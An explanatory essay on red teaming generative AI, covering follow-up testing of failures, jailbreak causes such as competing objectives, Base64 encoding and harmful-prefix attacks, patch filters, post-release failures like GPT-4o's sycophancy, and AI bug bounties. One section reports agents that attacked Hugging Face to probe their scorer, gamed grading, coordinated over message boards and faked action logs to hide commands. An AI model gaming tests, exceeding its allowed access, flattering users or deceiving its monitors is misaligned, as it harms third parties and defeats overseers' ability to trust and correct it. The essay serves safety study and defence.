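A single bad answer leaves several questions unanswered, even if the tester documents it perfectly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, still doesn't know after a prompt has produced something harmful. The team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. They have little idea why it worked or which other prompts would work too. Without a detailed policy, they may not even agree that the output is harmful. Ordinary security vulnerabilities are usually much easier to reproduce and explain.

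Follow-up testing can fill most of these gaps. It means repeating the failure, varying the prompt and its context, trying other languages and models, looking for a cause, and testing again after a patch.

### One wrong answer, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a tester gives a chatbot a 40-page rental contract and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The chatbot answers 30 days, but page 22 of the contract requires 75. She notices the error only because she has read the contract.

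The tester sends the same request 50 more times, each in a new conversation. The chatbot gets it wrong 18 times, or 36%, so the true failure rate is probably between 24% and 50%. She learns more from these repeats than she would have if two colleagues had run into the same failure by chance. She then rewords the question in ten ways and sends each version 20 times. The chatbot gets 71 of the 200 answers wrong, with between 4 and 11 errors for each version, so the wording is probably not the trigger.

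She now suspects that two features of the contract may be causing the failure: the clause is deep inside it, and 75 days is an unusual figure. To separate their effects, she makes three more versions and tries each one 50 times.

| | Clause on page 1 | Clause on page 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of 30 days | 0 of 50 wrong | 0 of 50 wrong |
| Notice of 75 days | 1 of 50 wrong | 18 of 50 wrong |

The chatbot fails when an unusual figure is deep in the document. It may also be missing the clause when the notice is 30 days, but answering correctly by guessing a common figure. To rule out lucky guesses, she asks for a nine-digit reference number on page 22 and gets 19 wrong answers in 50. She then tries 30 other long documents, including warranties, insurance policies and hospital discharge letters, ten times each. The chatbot gets 96 of 300 answers wrong, so the problem isn't limited to rent.

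Six speakers of other languages translate the contract for her, and the error rate stays between 30% and 44% in all six translations. Two models from other companies together make one error in 100 tries, while the developer's previous model makes 17 errors in 50 tries. The flaw therefore seems to be specific to this developer's models and to predate the current one, which suggests that the two versions share something in their training.

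She needs the developer's help to go further. An engineer looks through the long documents in the training material and finds that nearly every question had its answer on the first or last page. This is a plausible cause, but still a guess. To test it, the engineer trains two copies of the model, one with extra questions about every page and one with the same number of extra questions about only the first and last pages. The first copy makes 2 errors in 100 and the second makes 35. Since the copies differ only in where the answers were, this is good evidence that the placement of answers in training caused the errors.

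Suppose instead that the developer only adds 200 corrected rental contracts to the training data. The original request now works 50 times out of 50, and new rental contracts produce only 2 errors in 100, but warranties and discharge letters still produce 33 errors in 100. The patch has fixed the known case but not the underlying fault, so the flaw is systemic. If the cause had been a smudge on one scanned page, retyping that page would have stopped the errors, and no other document would have failed.

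| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Repeat the failure | One person with a script |
| Vary wording and context | One person with a script and some hypotheses |
| Try other languages | One speaker of each |
| Try other models | Access to other companies' models and to older versions |
| Find the cause | Training records, engineers and the means to retrain a model |
| Test fresh variants after a patch | People who did not help to make the patch |

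None of this takes hundreds of people. The tester collected 1,200 answers before anyone looked for the cause, and a script could mark them all because each question had one right answer. If the chatbot had been giving medical advice, someone qualified would have had to read the answers. More people would mainly have helped in noticing the error at the beginning and in suggesting variations later, since a tester who has never seen a discharge letter may not think of trying one.

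The 2024 judges at DEF CON asked for evidence from the early steps, and Microsoft's team followed some of the same steps. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a female secretary is weak evidence of bias. But if the generator were equally likely to draw a man or a woman, 33 or more of the 50 pictures would show a woman by chance less than 2% of the time.

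In another test, the team varied the form of the request. A model that accepts both text and images usually refused dangerous instructions when they were typed, but often complied when the same instructions were written on an image. The comparison revealed a weakness in how the model handled image input as a whole, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed to insufficient safety training.

Changing the language can also show that a problem is smaller than expected. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models, including the safety training, only in English. Its team tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Singapore's testers found much larger gaps, for example in Khmer. The results are compatible, since Chinese, Spanish and Dutch all have plenty of text online. Bullwinkel and colleagues say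 that languages with less online text need further study.

### Two causes behind many jailbreaks

A few outsiders can sometimes identify the likely cause of a failure without access to the model's training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 without seeing the models' inner workings or training data. They proposed that many seemingly unrelated jailbreaks have one of two causes.

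They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, it can add harmless-looking rules about how the answer should begin or which words it may not contain. The model has learned to follow such rules, and once it has begun a cooperative answer, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text.

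The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual code or format without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested about 30 methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, half of which were adapted from attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The developers had used such examples in their safety work, and both GPT-4 and Claude refused nearly all the requests when asked plainly. Yet for every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, at least one of the three best methods succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

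They also changed one element at a time, as the tester did with her contract. One method told GPT-4 how to begin its answer and worked on 22% of the 32 requests, but on only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another method banned the usual phrases of refusal and worked on 25%, but it never worked when the researchers reversed its rules. The first difference is only five requests and could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the second, which is eight requests against none.

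Wei and colleagues' comparison of models is good evidence for the critics' premise that developers patch individual examples without fixing their common cause. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The researchers write that no role-play attack worked on it, although their table shows one succeeding on 9% of requests. On GPT-4, three of the four popular role-play attacks they tested succeeded at least half the time. Anthropic's fix therefore worked well against a whole class of attacks, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format and remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

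A more capable model can also have flaws that a weaker one lacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read them, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones in the main version of the Base64 test. Testers who had found no such weakness in the older model would still have had to test the newer one for it.

Wei and two colleagues worked out this explanation by seeing what the cases had in common, but they did not find all the cases themselves. Users had been posting jailbreaks online for months, and the researchers took four of the attacks they studied from a sharing site. Their evidence about the cause is indirect, as they acknowledge, because they could not retrain either company's models.

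Later research has supported the explanation but not confirmed it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for such failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from tests that combined several kinds of attack.

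### Safety training that stops after the first words

With open-weight models, researchers can change the suspected cause and see what happens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with small models from Meta and Google in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply.

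In their tests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The researchers then took the version of the model without safety training and began each of its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2%. For Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85% to 1%.

Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching a model little more than how to begin a reply. Qi and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without safety training at each token of a harmful reply, and found that they differed far more at the beginning than later. They think ordinary training encourages this. People who write example answers rarely start a harmful reply and then break off to refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon starts nearly every reply to a harmful request with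 a refusal, so training rarely penalises what it would have written after a different start.

If this is a common cause, repairing it should reduce several kinds of failure at once. Qi and colleagues gave Llama further training with 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness, and measured the share of harmful answers under different attacks:

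| How the attack works | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| The attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| A program searches for text to add to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The attacker changes the settings that control randomness | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

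This is some of the best evidence that separate failures can share a cause, because one change to training reduced them all. The shared cause does not explain everything, since the text found by search still worked 18% of the time. A different experiment also suggests a shared cause. Retraining a model on 100 harmful examples can undo its safety training, and doing so raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues limited how far such retraining could shift the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

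Newer research both supports and complicates this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that, in all three models tested, suppresses unsafe text over a whole reply about three times as strongly as a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect is 2.7 times as strong as the standard method's. The models trained this way were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a reply, as Qi and colleagues would predict.

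*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, examines a model's internal activity partway through a reply. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activity there separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the reply grew longer. So the model carries information about harm well beyond the first few words. The fault may be that ordinary training doesn't make the model act on it.

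The explanations from 2023 and 2024 also overlap. If an attack dictates a cooperative opening for the model's reply, Wei and colleagues would attribute the attack's success to competing objectives, and Qi and colleagues would attribute it to shallow safety training. Both could be right at different levels of detail. A developer could count these explanations as one systemic flaw or two, so outsiders learn little from the total alone.

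### Whether a patch reaches the cause

Microsoft's team, which had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024, doesn't expect one round of fixes to be enough. For the Phi-3 language models, Microsoft used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which testers attack, developers repair, and testers attack again until the model resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft repeats the cycle partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

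Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think anyone can guarantee safety by technical means alone. Their goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers stand to gain. They draw on wide experience, but they give no figures for how often a failure returned after a fix, so their paper can't show how many fixes left the underlying cause in place.

One of their examples shows a thorough repair. A video-processing application used an outdated component that let attackers reach internal systems with a malicious file. Because the developers knew exactly what was wrong, they were able to remove the known vulnerability by updating the component, and to limit the damage from any similar vulnerability in the new version by running it in an environment cut off from the network.

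Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, provide the best evidence that a patch can protect against more than the examples it was built from. They took six known jailbreak strategies and gave each defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy. The most successful of their five defences used these attacks to train a filter that checks each request before it reaches the chatbot.

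Averaged over three chatbots, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen, such as the same strategy with a different code, by a factor of more than 15. When the filter was trained without the generated attacks, attackers succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on all of them. Peng and colleagues set the filter so that it refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

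This result weakens the premise that a developer with few examples can patch only those examples. One tester's report of one jailbreak may be enough for a developer to block most jailbreaks closely related to it. The comparison of defences also shows why the last step of the procedure matters. Given one example of each familiar kind of attack, a defence that looked for patterns of characters cut those attacks' success more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage on the new variants than the trained filter did. A developer who tested only the familiar kinds could easily have mistaken this defence for a general fix.

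But the filter doesn't change the chatbot itself, which will respond as before to any attack that gets through, so the flaw is still present by the definition used here. The variants also belonged to the same six strategies, so they were a much easier test than a seventh strategy would have been. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know about the defence might design attacks to evade it.

Even a large reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. If a jailbreak worked half the time and a filter made it 15 times less successful, it would still work about 3% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid repairs suit failures that each do little harm but may be inadequate where one harmful answer can cause a disaster.

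Microsoft's experience and Peng's results can be reconciled because a good patch can protect against one class of attacks, as Anthropic's training against role play did, while leaving the model open to others. Testers then have to find those, which starts another cycle of testing and patching.

### What small groups with good access have found

Before GPT-4o's release, testing caught a rare failure in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI was already worried that people might ask the model to copy someone's voice, but this imitation was unprompted. OpenAI writes only that it saw this "during testing", so an employee may have noticed it before any external tester did.

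OpenAI treated the voice imitation as a flaw in the model rather than a problem with a few recordings. It doesn't name a cause, but the imitation is probably possible because a single network handles both incoming and outgoing sound. In later training, OpenAI used only approved voices as examples of good answers. It also built a separate program that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. The program works regardless of what triggered the imitation, so OpenAI didn't need hundreds of cases to design it.

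OpenAI reports that the program caught every meaningful change of voice in its internal tests, but doesn't give the number of samples needed to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. The program also wrongly flags some normal speech, and ends more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English. OpenAI has contained the systemic flaw that a small group found, but acknowledges that the imitation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

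The Hugging Face incident was harder for a small group to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators could establish about why the agents did this. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

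The test was part of the cause. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the prescribed way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. A shared software store that didn't isolate its users let the agents find and message each other.

The records also suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the codes. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period found signs of interest in the scorer in 97. It was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. If OpenAI had only secured the answers,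 the more common motive would have remained.

Still, the investigators could not carry out the first step of the procedure on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. Nobody could rerun it with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated, so their account of the test's role rests on records rather than an experiment. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but the three investigators did not look into this.

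According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full root-cause analysis should cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Adding people would not have answered these questions in August, because the investigators lacked the necessary access and remit.

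More people would have helped the three investigators read the records. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents once missed a large amount of data and another time reported differences between datasets that did not exist. The investigators checked what they could and expect that other errors remain. They were also lucky that OpenAI invited them back twice. They began with about 285 records that OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion, and only later received nearly 1,200 chosen because the agents in them had used the message board.

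METR also notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards, and it cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report about unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. As with the attacks in the competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, the recurrence suggests that several companies' models share something that causes the behaviour. A small expert body with access to all of those models is well placed to notice such a pattern.

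### Proving a flaw and ruling one out

A tester can prove that a flaw exists with one good demonstration, but to rule it out she would have to test every prompt, setting and sequence of events that might trigger it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that makes this look hopeless for language models. If a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. In practice, testers can only show that a failure is rare under the conditions they tried.

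A low failure rate under those conditions can be misleading. When Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama 330 plainly worded harmful requests, it gave no harmful answers. If those requests are a fair sample of plain harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.9%. But when its reply was started with five tokens of a harmful answer, the same model failed 42% of the time. Another thousand people typing plain requests would have lowered the bound without finding this flaw.

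METR's investigators faced a similar problem because some agents had learned to make a record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 records contained such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not have detected a perfect fake. They argued that if agents had managed anything that ambitious, some less perfect attempts would probably have turned up too. This argument is reasonable, but METR doesn't claim to have ruled out perfect fakes.

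Calling a failure isolated raises the same difficulty. A tester who calls a failure systemic needs to show that several failures have one cause, but if she calls it isolated, she has to claim that no other inputs trigger the same fault, which no group of any size can fully check. If the tester with the rental contract had tried only more rental contracts after the hurried patch, she would have seen 2 errors in 100 and stopped investigating.

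## Failures that appeared only after release

Some flaws become apparent only after a model is released. This can happen because nobody tried the kind of use that exposes the flaw, or because somebody noticed a warning sign and the developer released the model anyway. Adding testers may prevent the first problem, but it does little good if the developer disregards what its existing testers report.

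### Bing Chat: conversations that went on too long

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing search engine's chatbot to selected people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft's own red team had already tested the chatbot. It ran on a version of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI's external testers had also examined. Microsoft's team still missed some failures, according to Fast Company Middle East. For example, the chatbot begged Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, to leave his wife.

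Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that in the first seven days, the chatbot could become repetitive in chats of 15 or more questions, or users could provoke it into answering in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The company suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone. Either fault could spoil a conversation on any subject, so the problem looks systemic, although Microsoft published no test of its explanation.

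Microsoft soon limited each conversation to six turns. This prevented failures that take fifteen questions to appear, whatever the topic, but it did not change the model's underlying tendencies, and Microsoft intended to raise the limit again.

Testing before release probably missed this problem because it didn't include long enough conversations. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine's chatbot for entertainment, and a few sessions lasted two hours. More testers holding short conversations would not have found the problem, but ten testers told to keep talking all afternoon might well have. However, Microsoft doesn't say what its testers saw, so someone may have noticed the problem and failed to persuade anyone else.

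### Gemini: a correction applied too widely

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google withdrew the feature three weeks later. Users had found that it inaccurately put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral in the week of the withdrawal and often played down or left out white people.

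*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation of the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

One tuning decision had therefore produced wrong pictures of many subjects, and blocking individual prompts would not have fixed the problem. The decision was meant to correct image generators' frequent habit of drawing only one type of person when the user doesn't specify. It introduced a new flaw, a risk of repairs that Microsoft's red team had warned about.

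The size of the testing group was probably not the problem. If one tester in ten had asked for a historical scene and received a wrong picture, a group of 50 would almost certainly have found the flaw. Raghavan mentions precautions against violent and sexual images and pictures of real people, but doesn't say who tested the feature or what they reported. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the errors were "completely unacceptable", according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*, but outsiders still can't tell whether testers missed the flaw or reported it. If they missed it, they may have been concentrating on the dangers Raghavan mentions, and one historian among them might have prevented the embarrassment.

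### GPT-4o: a warning that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI explained what its testers had noticed about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice "sycophancy".

OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's knowledge, behaviour and safety. Its own experts had also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". It had then run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI reserves external red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and mentions none for this update.

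Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the experts to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. The automated results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later said that decision was wrong.

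The release took two days and finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The failure surfaced quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI first attributed the problem to a bad combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. This failure is very similar to that of the invented chatbot that approved a wrong dose of cough syrup, and it is systemic for the same reason.

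Adding more people to the A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because they would have given the same sort of approval that had helped to cause the flaw. A few experts judged the model more accurately, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule them.

The expert testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" was a weak warning. They had encountered the flaw without recognising it, and nobody designed a test to follow up on their concern. Someone could have given the old and new versions the same fifty bad plans and counted how many each version praised. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

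OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the company later retired the model and said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. The withdrawn update had apparently exaggerated a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

### ChatGPT in 2026: danger spread over several conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a weakness that a tester could not find in any single conversation. A user may hint at harming himself or someone else in one conversation and make a related request in another. That request can look innocent when the model lacks context from the first conversation.

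By then, OpenAI had worked with mental health experts for more than two years. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them had foreseen the weakness, which events revealed it, or how long that took. But the product's design caused the flaw by giving the model too little of the earlier context, so it could affect many subjects. OpenAI now has a separate model write short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

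In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate of safe responses across several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, where earlier messages can also change the meaning of a later one, the rate for suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but because no rate can exceed 100%, the model must have failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm before the change.

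OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The rate is still striking because, seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had reported more than 95% reliability on another set of difficult long conversations. The tests and probably the models differed, but a developer that stopped testing after the earlier score would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

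This looks like another failure of coverage, and a larger group would not necessarily have prevented it. One tester who keeps the same account for a week, and knows what to try, could find the flaw that a thousand testers would miss if each opened a new account and held one conversation.

### What real use adds

Users greatly outnumber testers, so situations that testers rarely meet occur constantly among users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed certain signs of distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted those shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer rates, so the last column assumes they haven't changed.

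| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. They show the number of people in distress, not the number of bad answers. OpenAI says its changes made bad answers 65% to 80% less common, but doesn't say how common they were before. If ChatGPT gave bad answers to 1% of the 1.5 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 15,000 people a week. A random group of 111 ChatGPT users would have only a 15% chance of including anyone who showed those signs in a given week.

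The rates are uncertain, because a program that searches for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the program detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 630 users and wrongly flag about 10,000, so the uncorrected rate would be fifteen times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly. Even clinicians who read the model's answers agreed on which were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

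Real conversations can also be very long, which gives a model more chances to fail. In OpenAI's simulations of extended conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model, Digital Trends reports. Even at 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure, if failures were independent. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of Mpathic, said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that chatbots' advice tends to get worse as a conversation goes on. If so, the average would understate the danger near the end.

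Most users aren't trying to break the model. In an interview for *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes a "relational drift" in which people start using a chatbot for other things and gradually come to rely on it for advice about their lives. A test that opens with a plain statement of suicidal intent will not reproduce this drift. Mpathic found that models generally handled explicit danger well but missed subtler clues, especially in conversations about eating disorders.

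Users may never report a failure that they don't experience as one. A man in a manic episode who is told that his business plan is brilliant has good reason to give the answer a thumbs-up. People encounter a flaw far more often in real use than any testing group could, but they don't recognize it proportionally more often.

A small organisation can recognise some of these failures if developers share what they know about real use. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It made the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled when the user asked for fiction or role play about suicide. With special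 access from three developers, Transluce also studied how the consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test.

### Outside reports as a test that never ends

Everyone who uses a released model is, in a sense, part of one very large testing group, but the developer benefits only if somebody notices a failure and reports it to the right place. According to Longpre's talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, which covers a proposal by researchers from universities, industry and civil society, people who find a flaw usually email a single company, post about it on social media, or don't report it because they don't know where or how.

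Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, praises the companies' internal teams but doubts that they include fluent speakers of every language the companies' products support. He wants outside testing to complement the teams' work, and his group proposes borrowing three practices from computer security.

The simplest proposal is a standard flaw report, with fields that help a developer reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. Researchers who test a product in good faith would also get a safe harbour, meaning legal protection from lawsuits and similar action. Reports would go to everyone who can help. If a jailbreak works on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all four should hear of it. If someone has planted harmful material in training data, the supplier of the data and the companies that build products on the model may also need to know.

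Shared reports would bear directly on the critics' premise about recognition. Suppose one user in a million meets a certain flaw each week, and one in a hundred of those users reports it. With a billion users, that makes ten reports a week. If those reports are scattered across private inboxes and social media, they look unrelated. If they are in one register, with the same details for each, an analyst has a reasonable chance of seeing what they have in common and noticing that several companies' models share the fault. Someone would still have to sort genuine reports from a great many mistaken ones, and Longpre's group had not yet built the system when he gave the talk.

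Even a few outside testers can find flaws after release. OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with alerts to parents when a child's conversations suggest danger. On 7 October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that in its tests, which used little more than a dozen accounts, alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all.

OpenAI disputed the result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Linking a parent's account to a child's can take hours, and the company thought most of the testing might have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. A shared record of when each account was linked, each message sent and each alert received would settle most of the dispute,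 and standard flaw reports are meant to supply such details.

### How reward rules exclude rare and systemic flaws

Some developers already pay for reports through bug bounties. OpenAI has had one for ordinary security vulnerabilities since April 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it had paid rewards for 409 of them by March 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) announced a second bounty, for safety problems such as a web page whose hidden text makes an AI agent leak the user's data. Reports of such attacks qualify only if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

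*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this threshold as far too high. The post treats it as a rule for every report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacked agents. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that issues in general must be "consistently reproducible". The programme's terms allow less reliable attacks with serious effects, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

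That proof takes many tries when a failure is rare. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a researcher needs about 3,000 more tries for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Yet if ten million people sent similar prompts in a week, about 10,000 of them would get the dangerous answer. The threshold for hijacked agents also leaves out rare failures. A trap that works on 5% of agents falls short of the 50% threshold, but it would hijack about 500 agents if 10,000 visited the page.

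Developers have a reason for such rules, because they have to check every report and then test the repair. If an attack works half the time, five unsuccessful attempts in a row after a patch are fairly good evidence that the patch has helped. If it works once in 1,000 tries, the developer would need thousands of attempts for similar evidence. A better rule might require the number of failures, the number of attempts and a complete log, so that the failure rate can be weighed against the harm. The organisers at DEF CON in 2024 already had software that kept such a log.

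Another condition may exclude more of the systemic flaws. OpenAI considers a report outside its listed categories if it shows a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a systemic flaw often has no discrete remedy. An outsider could have reproduced GPT-4o's sycophancy repeatedly, but fixing it meant changing the balance of rewards during training, which outsiders could not see. The condition favours reports of isolated failures, which are the easiest to patch.

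By late 2026, at least three large developers were paying for some AI-specific reports. The details for Anthropic and Google come from the forum post.

| Programme | What it rewards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Excludes jailbreaks in general |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, up to $50,000 | Private |
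| Anthropic | New jailbreaks that work across a set of harmful biological questions, up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a nondisclosure agreement |
| Google | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks and similar attacks, up to $20,000 | Excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, and false statements |

The biology programme started as a temporary bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward. None of the listed categories clearly covers a chatbot that flatters people or mishandles a user in distress. In announcing its safety bounty, OpenAI also did not promise legal protection or the sharing of reports with other developers, so the bounty adopts only part of what Longpre's group wants.

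The safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the forum post appeared. The post's author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects.

### Learning from release without harming too many people

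The obvious objection to learning from failures after release is that the public gets hurt in the meantime. In Fast Company Middle East, Bartolo, Carlon and Giansiracusa accuse technology companies of releasing flawed products and leaving the public to find the faults for free. They want paid testing to continue throughout a product's life.

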